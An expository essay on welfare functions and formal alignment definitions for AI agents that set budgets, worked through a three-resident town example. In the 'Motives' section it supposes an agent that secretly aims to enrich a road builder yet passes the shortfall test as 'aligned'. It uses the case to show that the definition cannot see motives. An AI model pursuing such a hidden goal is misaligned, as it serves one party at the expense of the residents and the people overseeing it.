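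Other axioms lead to other families. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) compares the power mean with the Kolm and Gini families, which also range from the average to the minimum. In the Kolm family, adding the same amount to everyone's utility raises welfare by that amount, so the zero point no longer matters, but the size of the unit does. In the Gini family, each person's weight depends on their rank, and the worst-off person has the largest weight. Half the average plus half the minimum belongs to this family.

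A single q may also be too rigid. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes how a power mean ranks outcomes, so it weighs people the same way in a disaster as in good times. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies choices such as the allocation of ventilators, where a hospital might want to save as many people as possible in desperate times but give priority to the worst-off otherwise. Its formula takes the lowest weighted average of utilities over a range of possible weights. The range can widen or narrow with the level of welfare, so aversion to inequality can change with circumstances.

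### Who chooses q

Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave q open and set aside the informational basis as a philosophical question outside their paper's scope. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when generative AI tools should ask their users questions, similarly treats aversion to inequality as a parameter that people can set to suit their ethical or policy priorities.

If the town voted on q, the residents would in effect be voting on the budget, because they know which budget each value of q leads to. The first two would vote for a q above 0.32 and the third for one below −2.98. Choosing q before anyone knows their own position would avoid this, and Harsanyi's argument for the average starts from a similar idea. But in a real society, most people already know roughly whether they are rich or poor.

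Guarantees are much easier to prove for q = 1, because a sample of citizens gives a good estimate of the average but can easily miss the worst-off person. This convenience could also influence the choice of q, but it is a poor reason to care less about the worst-off.

### Learning q from past decisions

Officials often make these trade-offs without specifying a value of q. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, American health officials closed schools, which helped medically vulnerable people at the expense of students and parents. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies whether one can infer from such decisions which power mean an official has in mind.

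If an official weighs the town's residents equally and chooses Y, the official's q must lie between −2.98 and 0.32. Further choices between other options would narrow the range.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove how the number of judgements needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of people, N. They consider officials who score each option and officials who only pick the better of two. In both cases, they separate problems where each person's weight is known, for instance because everyone counts equally, from problems where it also has to be learned.

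| Type of judgement | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A welfare score for each option | Does not grow with N | N log N |
| A choice between two options | log N | N log N |
| A choice that is wrong with probability ρ | log N / (1 − 2ρ)² | N log N / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| A choice that is less reliable when the options are close | Does not grow with N | N log N |

The log N for choices between two options arises because the better option can switch back and forth only a limited number of times as q rises. This limits how many patterns of choices the power means can produce, so a modest number of examples is enough to tell them apart.

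In the last row, the probability of choosing Y over X is 1 / (1 + (W_q(X) / W_q(Y))^β), where β is the choice sharpness, which is higher when choices follow welfare more reliably. With q = 0, an official picks Y over X 53 percent of the time if β is 1 and 79 percent of the time if β is 10.

These growth rates are encouraging, but the guarantees are very loose. For three residents with equal weights and error-free choices, the bound requires roughly two million comparisons, more decisions than any official makes, to ensure with 95 percent confidence that the learned q is at most 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting choices than the best q. The bound covers the worst case, and far fewer comparisons may be enough in practice.

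The experiments use data from an American nonprofit that distributes donated food. Earlier research had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, value sending a donation to each of hundreds of possible recipients. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a q and a set of weights, generated noisy judgements from them, and tested whether their algorithm could recover both. With scores generated at q = 2.72, the estimates approached the true values as the data grew and the noise shrank. With pairwise choices generated at q = −1.62, the algorithm still predicted choices well, but its estimates of q varied more. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing q affects the formula's fit to the choices less when q is negative. If so, q is hardest to estimate in the range where the formula gives the most weight to the worst-off.

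Since the judgements were simulated, the experiments show that the method can find a q when there is one, but not that real officials follow any power mean. Past decisions also reflect lobbying, mistakes and unequal regard for different people. An official who chooses X may be using the average, or may be using the geometric mean but giving the third resident a weight of 20 percent instead of one third. Learning the weights could expose such a bias, but an agent that only imitated the official would repeat it.

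### A short list of policies for every q

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) compute a small set of policies, called a portfolio, instead of committing to one q. For every q up to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves a fraction α of the best attainable welfare.

The algorithm starts with a q so low that the power mean is at most 1/α times the minimum, and finds the best policy for that q. For every lower q, this policy achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible power mean. The algorithm then searches for a higher q up to which the policy still achieves this fraction, finds the best policy for that q, and repeats until it reaches q = 1.

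The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. This bound does not depend on the number of people. It holds because the best attainable welfare can rise by at most a factor of κ between the lowest q and q = 1, and a new policy is needed only after a sizeable part of that rise. With rewards between 1 and 10 and α = 0.9, the expression comes to about 22.

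In practice the sets were smaller. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health information to mothers by automated voice message. Health workers can also phone a limited number of women each week, and a policy decides whom they call. Different reward functions gave priority to different age, income or education groups. Kim and colleagues compared their portfolios with the best policies for randomly chosen values of q and with randomly chosen policies. The table gives the fraction of the best attainable welfare that each set achieved at the value of q where it did worst.

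| Number of policies | Portfolio | Random values of q | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.635 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |

"Best attainable" here means best among a fixed set of already trained policies, so an untried policy might do better. One policy achieved 92 percent for every q, which suggests that disagreement about q would matter fairly little here. It mattered more in a simulation of aid after a natural disaster, where a portfolio of one policy achieved only 71 percent and a portfolio of four was needed to exceed 99 percent.

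Kim and colleagues apply the power mean to people's total rewards over all periods, while Berdoz and Wattenhofer apply it in each period and then add up the results. The argument for a small portfolio should hold for both measures, since it relies mainly on welfare rising with q, which it does in both.

Learning q and drawing up a portfolio both leave open which q an agent should use. A learned q describes one official's decisions, and someone still has to decide whether the agent should imitate that official. A portfolio shows decision-makers who gains from each policy before they choose, so they may pick the policy that favours their own supporters and cite its q to justify the choice. Both methods also assume that everyone's utilities are already known and can be compared.

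In the town, always choosing Y achieves at least 75 percent of the best attainable welfare for every q up to 1. Adding "always Z" to the list raises this minimum to 84 percent. If the list can contain only policies that choose the same budget every year, reaching 90 percent also requires "always X", which leaves the residents with all three budgets to choose from.

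## Social welfare over time and under uncertainty

The power mean gives one number for one state of the town. An agent that sets budgets every year needs a number for a whole future, and it does not know which future it will get. Berdoz and Wattenhofer calculate the social welfare of each year and add up the results. For most values of q, this can lead an agent to choose a policy even though everyone prefers another available one.

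### The Social Markov Decision Process

A Social Markov Decision Process is a Markov decision process in which the reward for an action is the expected social welfare of the next state:

r(s, a) = E[ W_q(u(s′)) ]

Here s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, u(s′) is the list of everyone's utilities in s′, and E averages over the possible next states. The actions include only those that people have delegated to the agent.

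Suppose one of the town's budgets leads to X with probability 0.7, but to Z with probability 0.3 because the road builder may go bankrupt. The geometric mean of the residents' utilities is 4.33 in X and 4 in Z. The agent calculates the welfare of each outcome first and then averages, so the reward is 0.7 × 4.33 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.23. Averaging each resident's utility first would give 7.5, 7.5 and 1.9, whose geometric mean is 4.75.

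The expected discounted social welfare of a policy π is the sum of these yearly figures:

𝒲^π(s) = E[ W_q(u(s₁)) + γW_q(u(s₂)) + γ²W_q(u(s₃)) + … ]

where s₁ is the state after the first action, s₂ the state after the second, and so on. To make different years comparable, Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the people, their utilities, the meaning of the numbers and the formula W all stay the same.

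They then prove that 𝒲^π is the ordinary value function of π in the MDP with reward r. Their definitions differ only in that the value function adds up rewards, which are already averages over the next state, while 𝒲^π adds up the welfare of the states the agent actually reaches. The results are equal because averaging over the next state in each situation, and then over all possible situations, is the same as averaging over the next state directly, just as regional averages weighted by population give the national average.

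The proof is short, but it lets us apply decades of results on MDPs. The most important is the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent can therefore plan one step at a time. Under mild technical conditions, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

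### Who comes out ahead depends on the order of operations

Two people and four policies are enough to show what the yearly calculation leaves out.

- Equal shares: both people have a utility of 4 every year.
- Taking turns: the first person has 9 and the second 1 in the first year, the reverse in the second year, and so on.
- One coin toss: a coin toss at the start decides who has 9 every year and who has 1.
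- Favouritism: the first person has 9 every year and the second has 1.

With a γ of 0.9, taking turns gives the two people discounted totals of 52.1 and 47.9, while equal shares give them 40 each. If each person cares about their own discounted total, both prefer taking turns. But if a policy is scored by taking the minimum across the two people each year and then summing the discounted minimums, equal shares score 40 and taking turns scores only 10, because the worse-off person gets 1 each year.

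The table shows the scores by the minimum for three different orders of calculation.

| Order of calculation | Equal shares | Taking turns | One coin toss | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine people each year, then add up the years and average over chance | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Add up each person's years, combine people, then average over chance | 40 | 47.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Add up each person's years, average over chance, then combine people | 40 | 47.9 | 50 | 10 |

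The three orders have names in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from several rewards at once, such as one per person. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call them returns of scalarised rewards, expected scalarised returns and scalarised expected returns. "Scalarised" means turned into a single number, a "return" is a total over time, and the position of "expected" shows when the averaging over chance happens. The Social Markov Decision Process uses the first order, and Kim and colleagues use the other two for their portfolios of policies.

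The three orders always agree when W is the average, because sums and averages can be taken in any order. Equal shares then score 40 and the other three policies score 50. The orders can disagree for any other q. For example, under the geometric mean, taking turns scores 30 when calculated yearly but 50 when calculated from totals. In the yearly calculation, equal shares score higher than taking turns for every q below one half.

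The definition in the first row of the table also fails to distinguish taking turns from favouritism. Both get the same score for any q, because each year contains one 9 and one 1. An agent that follows the definition therefore has no reason to let the second person have a turn.

Applying fairness to each person's total over time avoids this. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) compares policies by each person's expected discounted total. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if the total for the worst-off person, the combined total for the two worst-off, and so on up to the whole group are all at least as large, and at least one is larger. Taking turns Lorenz-dominates equal shares because the worse-off person gets 47.9 instead of 40, and both people together get 100 instead of 80. The case for equal shares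 depends entirely on judging each year separately, where neither option dominates because (9, 1) has the larger sum and (4, 4) the larger minimum.

### When each order makes sense

Mertens and colleagues recommend scalarised expected returns when an agent uses a policy so often that only the averages matter, as with a company that processes thousands of videos a day. Expected scalarised returns suit cases where only one outcome matters, such as a patient who undergoes a treatment once. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy is on average 50 percent better than another on both objectives, yet has zero utility in every run. Expected scalarised returns seem the better fit for a government, because a country has only one history.

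Calculating welfare in each period is reasonable when a bad period does harm that later ones cannot undo. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of three workers who share three tasks involving a toxic substance. Harm rises steeply when a worker takes in around 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. An agent trained on daily harm mostly kept the workers on tasks that matched their skill. By the example's numbers, the most skilled worker would take in about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily threshold but comes to 525 units in 30 days. An agent trained on monthly harm rotated the workers and kept them all near 400 units a month, but exposed them to more than 25 on some days. An agent trained on long-run average doses protected two workers but let the least experienced one come to harm. The experiment is only a small proof of concept, but it shows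 that measuring harm on one timescale can miss harm on another.

A similar defence of the yearly minimum works only if the utilities are wrong. If a utility of 1 meant near-starvation, which no good year could make up for, the two people would not prefer taking turns, and adding up their utilities would misrepresent what they want.

The main reason to calculate welfare each year is to keep the mathematics simple. Suppose two people take turns receiving 9 and 1 for two years, without discounting. The geometric mean of their totals (10, 10) is 10, but the geometric means of the two years add up to 3 + 3 = 6. Welfare calculated from totals therefore can't be split into a part for now and a part for later, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that this invalidates the Bellman equation. The best action then depends on what each person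 has already received. If the totals so far are 20 and 5, the second person should have the next good year, but the first should if those totals are reversed.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restores an ordinary MDP by adding each person's running total to the state. The proof covers undiscounted totals over a fixed number of periods. This adds two numbers to the state for two people but millions for a country, where keeping a record of how well each citizen has fared would be burdensome. An agent could instead keep totals for groups and still notice that one region never gets a turn.

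### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 explains why the average is the exception. It is about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and it has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking is complete and transitive. It is continuous, so small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict preference. It is also independent, which means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third into both does not change which is better.
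- Society's ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. This is the Pareto principle for prospects. A stronger version adds that if a prospect is better for someone and worse for nobody, society prefers it.

The conclusion is that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_Nu_N + b

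With the stronger version of the Pareto principle, the weights are positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. For two people it goes roughly as follows:

1. Compare a coin toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1) with a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). In both, each person has an even chance of 9 or 1. Both people are therefore indifferent, and by the Pareto principle society is too.
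2. Society ranks prospects by expected welfare, so ½W(9, 9) + ½W(1, 1) = ½W(9, 1) + ½W(1, 9). The same holds for any other pair of levels. Rearranged, this means that raising one person from 1 to 9 adds the same amount to welfare however the other person is doing.
3. When a choice affects only one person, the Pareto principle makes society rank the prospects exactly as that person does. Welfare must then rise in proportion to that person's utility, which leaves only a weighted sum.

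The equation in step 2 fails for the minimum, which gives 5 on the left and 1 on the right, and for the geometric mean, which gives 5 and 3. It holds for the average, which gives 5 on both sides.

An agent in a Social Markov Decision Process maximizes the expected value of W_q, so it satisfies the premise about society's ranking. Unless q is 1, it must therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle for prospects. Mongin and Pivato (2016) give an example in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. One coin toss leads to utilities of (9, 81) or (81, 9), and another to (25, 64) or (64, 25). Both people expect 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But with q = ½, welfare is 36 under the first and 42.25 under the second, however the coin lands, so the agent chooses the second. The earlier example of taking turns involves the same conflict, with alternating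 years instead of the two sides of a coin.

The theorem does not make the weights equal. Equal weights require everyone's utilities to be on a common scale, so someone still has to decide whether to multiply the third resident's utilities by 5. The theorem also allows the weights to change whenever people's preferences do. Mongin (1994) proved a version for social welfare functionals, which cover all possible preferences at once and can keep the weights fixed.

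### Fair chances and fair outcomes

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise about society's ranking. Suppose an agent can give one of two people a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. It can toss a coin to decide who gets the 1, or give it to the first person. The sum is 1 either way, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

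This objection applies to a Social Markov Decision Process with any q, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same welfare whenever W treats people alike. It also does not require expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato show that it needs only symmetric treatment of people and the assumption that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever it is indifferent between their outcomes in every possible case.

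One of Harsanyi's two replies was that whoever decides for society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that the dispute is about what those standards are. An example from the economist Mark Machina illustrates Sen's point. A mother with one present and two children prefers drawing lots to choosing which child gets it, and it is hard to see what is irrational about that.

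Harsanyi's other reply was that a lottery has already taken place. He argued that before birth both people had, in effect, the same chance of becoming the one whom the agent favours, so another coin toss adds no fairness. But this argument would justify any favouritism, and it offers little to the third resident of the town, who never had a real chance of being someone else.

Valuing fair chances complicates an agent's job. After the coin lands in the first person's favour, the agent faces the same choice as before and would want to toss again unless it remembered that the second person had already had a chance. Here too, the current state is enough only if it includes a record of past coin tosses.

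Others keep the premise about society's ranking and give up the Pareto principle for prospects. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) note that many commentators read Harsanyi's theorem as bad news, because anyone who wants to give more priority to the worst-off than the theorem permits must choose between irrationality and paternalism. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has defended the second option, which means judging outcomes as they will be after chance is resolved. He and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue that one should decide as one would with full information. In Mongin and Pivato's example, both people prefer the first coin toss only because neither knows who will lose. The agent doesn't know either, but it knows that someone will end up with 9 instead of 25 and would then wish the agent had chosen differently. This makes overriding the two people's agreement seem much less paternalistic.

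The choice has practical consequences. According to Mongin and Pivato, the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico observed that judging final outcomes typically justifies spending more on risks that expose everyone to a small chance of harm but severely harm a few people, such as terrorist attacks and natural disasters.

However, Fleurbaey's argument supports only part of the Social Markov Decision Process. It gives a reason to combine people's utilities before averaging over chance, which favours equal shares over one coin toss, but no reason to combine them before adding up the years. Two people who take turns already know what they will get each year, so full information would not change their minds. The argument therefore supports expected scalarised returns, the second row of the table, rather than the first.

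### A ranking of states is not enough

The axioms for combining people's utilities determine at most how W ranks states. Cubing every value of W would leave that ranking unchanged, but it would change which risks the agent takes. If W is the average utility, the values of X, Y and Z are 6.33, 5.33 and 4. An even chance of X or Z has an expected value of 5.17, so the agent prefers the certainty of Y. After cubing, the values are 254, 152 and 64, and the even chance has an expected value of 159, so the agent prefers the gamble. Cubing can also change the agent's choices when it adds up W over several years, because a sum also depends on the size of the differences between values.

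Berdoz and Wattenhofer's paper contains this ambiguity. Their main text uses the geometric mean for q = 0, while a table in their appendix gives the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. The two formulas rank states identically, but they can rank policies differently when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one policy gives both people a utility of 4 for certain, while another gives both of them 9 or both of them 1, depending on a coin toss. The expected geometric mean is 4 for the first policy and 5 for the second. The expected sum of logarithms is 2.77 for the first and 2.20 for the second, so the order reverses.

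This example gives a good argument for the power mean. The two people share the same fate, so neither gains at the other's expense, and both expect more from the coin toss. If society should follow people's own preferences whenever everyone's fate is the same, then W has to equal the common utility when all utilities are equal, up to a choice of zero and unit. The power mean meets this requirement, unlike the sum of logarithms. Fleurbaey defends a criterion of this kind for whole lives. But this ethical principle does not follow from the five conditions that Berdoz and Wattenhofer list.

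The argument also assumes that each person's utilities already reflect their attitude to risk, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do but ratings from 1 to 10 may not. Sen raised a related objection to Harsanyi. U can represent a person's preferences between lotteries, but so can U³ if a lottery's utility doesn't have to equal its expected utility. The axioms don't imply that U, rather than U³, measures welfare, so a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of welfare. Mongin and Pivato accept this reasoning but think critics often overstate it, because the axioms leave open what U measures and additional axioms could settle the question in Harsanyi's favour.

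### Discounting and later generations

Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify the discount factor γ by people's preference for immediate rewards. That preference is a reason to discount one's own future but a poor reason to discount someone else's, and over long periods the people who gain from a decision are not the ones who bear its burdens.

With a γ of 0.9, everything after the first 30 years gets only about 4 percent of the total weight. Suppose a policy raises everyone's utility by one point in each of the first five years, but lowers it from 10 to 1 in every year after the thirtieth. The discounted gain is 4.1 and the discounted loss is 3.8, so the agent adopts the policy. With a γ of 0.99, the agent would reject the policy, because the discounted gain is 4.9 and a loss to later generations of only about 0.07 points a year would outweigh it.

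Mongin and Pivato mention an interpretation of Harsanyi's formula in which the individuals are successive generations and the weights are discount factors. A γ below 1 then gives later generations smaller weights. Anonymity rules out such unequal weights between people living in the same year, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer impose no similar condition between years. One defensible reason for unequal weights is that later generations may never exist. If the town had a 1 percent chance each year of being abandoned, that alone would justify a γ of 0.99, but hardly one of 0.9. However, guarantees about an agent's policy become much harder to obtain as γ approaches 1.

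People alive today also differ in how patient they are. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a one-time cost of $1 million each, after which it earns each of them $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives their discounted payoffs in millions of dollars.

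| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice and Bob receive identical amounts of money, but Alice wants to expand immediately and Bob never wants to. The sum is highest if they wait two years, because Bob's weight shrinks faster than Alice's. They count equally at first, but after two years a dollar for Alice has four times the weight of a dollar for Bob. In the long run, the most patient person's wishes dominate.

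The agent has to know how many years have passed, because the hotel looks the same each year until the expansion. An agent that looked only at the current state could at best expand with a fixed probability each year. A probability of 1/4 gives a sum of 13.67. (The paper describes 1/4 as the probability of not expanding, but its figure matches a 1/4 probability of expanding.) Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large cases. An agent that can count the years can find the best policy efficiently, provided that no two discount factors are too close together. It therefore seems worth including the calendar year in the state to respect differences in patience.

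### People who disagree about the odds

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but residents who argue about a budget often want similar things and disagree about what the budget will do. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved that the theorem fails when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose two people and society all maximize expected utility, each with their own probabilities, and society respects the two people's unanimous preferences. If the two people have different utilities and agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, their probabilities must be identical.

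Mongin traced the problem to "spurious unanimity". Mongin and Pivato illustrate it with a project with two possible results. One person gains 20 under the first result and loses 10 under the second, and the other person's gains and losses are reversed. Each believes that the result that benefits them has a 60 percent chance of occurring. Both therefore expect to gain 8 and support the project, but they base their support on contradictory forecasts. The example is more troubling if the loss is 25 instead of 10, because both people still expect to gain 2 although together they are certain to lose 5.

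Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society should respect unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society then adds up people's utilities and uses a weighted average of their beliefs. But averaging beliefs can discard information. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, there are three possibilities, and two people each give the second a probability of only 4 percent. One has reliable evidence that rules out the third, and the other has reliable evidence that rules out the first. Together they know that the second is true, but the average of their beliefs still gives it a probability of 4 percent.

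A Social Markov Decision Process avoids these problems by using a single set of probabilities, which in practice come from the agent's world model, and ignoring the residents' own forecasts. This prevents spurious unanimity, but the agent may then impose a budget that every resident expects to be worse than another. That is easier to accept if the world model has a good forecasting record.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, instead respect each person's beliefs. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 =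 27. Both prefer this bet, but they prove that no robot with fixed weights for the two people's utilities can carry it out.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. Such a policy must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought the cake was 90% likely to be red while Bob thought it was 10% likely. If the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake, which is worth 30 to her and 0 to Bob, then scores 27, while splitting it, which is worth 20 to each, scores 20. When everyone has the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.

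After ten independent observations like the red cake, Alice's weight would be about 3.5 billion times Bob's. Critch and Russell suggest applying the rule to contracts, treaties and joint ventures, where the parties know each other's beliefs and have agreed to the terms. The rule is much worse for a town, because a resident with poor access to information would lose influence over the budget with each wrong forecast, even though they would still need the bus just as much.

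## Alignment as the gap between a policy and the best attainable policy

Expected discounted social welfare, 𝒲^π(s), gives each policy π a value from each starting state s. That value alone does not show how well an agent governs. A low figure could mean that the agent makes bad decisions, or that the country is poor and no agent could do much better. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore compare the policy with the best one available from the same state, and define three degrees of alignment:

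- Aligned. The welfare shortfall is zero from every state.
- ε-approximately aligned. From every state s, the shortfall is at most ε, a tolerance greater than zero: 𝒲^π(s) ≥ max 𝒲^π′(s) − ε, where the maximum is over all policies π′.
- δ-ε-probably approximately aligned (PAA). For every state s, the same inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at least 0 and less than 1.

Researchers who study Markov decision processes already call a policy ε-optimal if it meets the inequality in every state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer apply this standard to social welfare and prove that PAA policies exist if the agent's world model is accurate enough.

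### Every state and every policy

"Every state" includes floods and debt crises that may never happen. Testing every state also prevents an agent from passing by putting off its bad decisions until discounting makes them look small. Suppose the town's state includes the calendar year, and the agent chooses Y for 30 years and X after that. The shortfall under the geometric mean, which favours Y, is 0.26 measured from today and 6.1 measured from year 30 onwards. With a tolerance of 1, the policy would pass if only today's state counted, but it fails because the later states count too.

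The maximum is over all policies, including ones nobody knows how to find. The best policy takes the true odds into account but cannot foresee chance outcomes. The maximum does not depend on how the society is governed now. Always choosing Y has a shortfall of 10 under the average. If the town already did this, switching to an agent with a shortfall of 15 would leave it worse off, even though the agent would be 15-approximately aligned. People deciding whether to hand over power should therefore also compare the agent directly with their current government.

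### What the probability refers to

The agent that Berdoz and Wattenhofer construct asks a random sample of citizens for their utilities and draws random possible futures from its world model, so its estimates, and therefore its decisions, can differ between runs. The δ in the definition allows for unlucky draws.

For example, suppose the town's agent can survey only two of the three residents and picks the budget those two rate highest on average. If it draws the first and second residents, or the second and third, it picks X. If it draws the first and third, it picks Y, because their average is 5.5 for Y and 5 for X. An agent that surveys once and keeps to the result has a shortfall of zero with probability 2/3 and of 10 with probability 1/3. It is PAA with a δ of 1/3 for any tolerance.

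An agent that draws a new pair every year chooses X two thirds of the time and Y one third of the time. Its shortfall averaged over its surveys is 3.3, so it is 3.3-approximately aligned without any δ. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the same kind of averaging to turn a small chance of error into a slightly larger ε.

A policy that involves no sampling, such as "always Y", either meets the tolerance or does not, so δ makes no difference. The word "probably" describes the procedure that produces the decisions.

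A δ of 0.05 means that the procedure has a 95 percent chance of producing a good plan for any given state. This is different from a 95 percent chance that things will go well for the society, because 𝒲 already averages over good and bad luck. δ also excludes the chance that the world model is badly wrong, since the guarantee assumes a limit on the model's error. The probability applies to each state separately, not to all states at once. For example, if a procedure always plans badly for exactly one of 20 states, chosen at random, each state has a 95 percent chance of a good plan, but no run produces good plans for all 20.

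### Comparison with "probably approximately correct" learning

The name is modelled on "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. For example, a program that learns to recognise spam receives a random batch of correctly labelled emails. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must learn a rule that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new emails from the same source. The δ allows for the chance that the batch is unrepresentative, and ε allows for the mistakes the rule still makes when the batch is representative.

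The analogy is loose. Valiant's ε is a fraction between 0 and 1, whereas the ε in PAA is an amount of welfare. A spam filter can misclassify every email of some rare type and still have a low overall error rate, but a PAA policy has to meet its tolerance even when it starts from a rare state.

The most important difference is where the samples come from. The spam filter's examples come from real email, so more examples bring it closer to the truth. The governing agent draws its possible futures from its own world model. If the model wrongly gives the town's road builder no chance of going bankrupt, even a million draws will contain no bankruptcies.

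Berdoz and Wattenhofer also require less efficiency than efficient PAC learning does. The number of examples an efficient PAC learner needs grows at most polynomially as the tolerances shrink. They require only that the number of calls to the world model and the number of answers from citizens not depend on the number of possible states, which is usually infinite.

### How large is a shortfall of 10?

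Under the geometric mean, choosing X instead of Y loses about 0.61 a year, for a total shortfall of about 6.1. The table shows the shortfalls of the three simplest policies. The percentages are out of 90, the difference between the lowest possible value (10) and the highest (100).

| Policy | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0 | 6.1 (7%) | 30 (33%) |
| Always Y | 10 (11%) | 0 | 10 (11%) |
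| Always Z | 23.3 (26%) | 9.3 (10%) | 0 |

Interpreting ε requires knowing the utility scale and the discount factor. If residents rated budgets from 10 to 100 instead of from 1 to 10, the shortfall of "always Y" under the average would rise from 10 to 100. It would also be 100 on the original scale with a γ of 0.99. Dividing the shortfall by the range of possible discounted totals gives 11 percent in all of these cases.

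Even after division, the geometric mean still depends on where the scale's zero point is set. The full range can also be much wider than the range the agent can affect. Under the average, the worst possible policy in the town, "always Z", falls short by 26 percent, so a tolerance of 30 percent would accept every policy. Measured against the distance between the best and worst policies, "always Y" falls short by 43 percent rather than 11.

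The same tolerance ε also permits shortfalls that are spread very differently over time. If ε is 10, utility could be one point lower every year forever, or everyone could fall from a utility of 10 to 1 for a single year, which is a shortfall of only 9. Anyone who sets ε should check how bad the worst permitted year is.

### Motives

An agent's motives play no part in these definitions. Suppose the town's agent cares only about enriching the road builder and therefore picks X every year. Under the average, its shortfall is zero, so it counts as aligned. An agent that wants the highest average but picks Z because it wrongly believes Z achieves this has a shortfall of 23.3. Many AI safety researchers would classify the two agents the other way round, because they use "intent alignment" to mean that an agent is trying to do what people want.

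*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) studies the one-person version of this problem. A robot that maximizes its own reward function is exactly aligned with a person if every policy that is optimal by the robot's rewards is also optimal by the person's, even if the two reward functions are quite different. A robot can behave well without meeting this condition. For example, a robot whose rewards are all zero is indifferent between all policies, so it might follow the policy that is best for the person by chance and have no reason to continue.

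If a policy is close to the best in every state, residents lose little by not knowing the motives behind it, at least until circumstances change. If the town added a budget with an even bigger road and utilities of 10, 1 and 1, the road builder's friend would switch to it, and its shortfall would rise from 0 to 23.3. The town could have predicted this if it had known the motive. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's agent chooses by explicitly calculating welfare, but the road builder's friend would also count as aligned under their definition as long as the list of budgets stayed the same.

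### Who loses, and compared with which options

The shortfall is a net figure. Under budget Y, the first resident loses 1 point a year compared with X, the second loses 4 and the third gains 2, for a net loss of 3 points, or 1 per person. Now suppose another budget gave the residents 3, 5 and 8, the same scores as Y in a different order. Compared with X, the first would lose 6, the second would lose 4 and the third would gain 7, again a net loss of 3. The two budgets have the same shortfall for every q, because a power mean does not depend on who gets which score, but the first resident is 5 points worse off under the new budget than under Y. A report on an agent should therefore include each group's gains and losses next to the shortfall.

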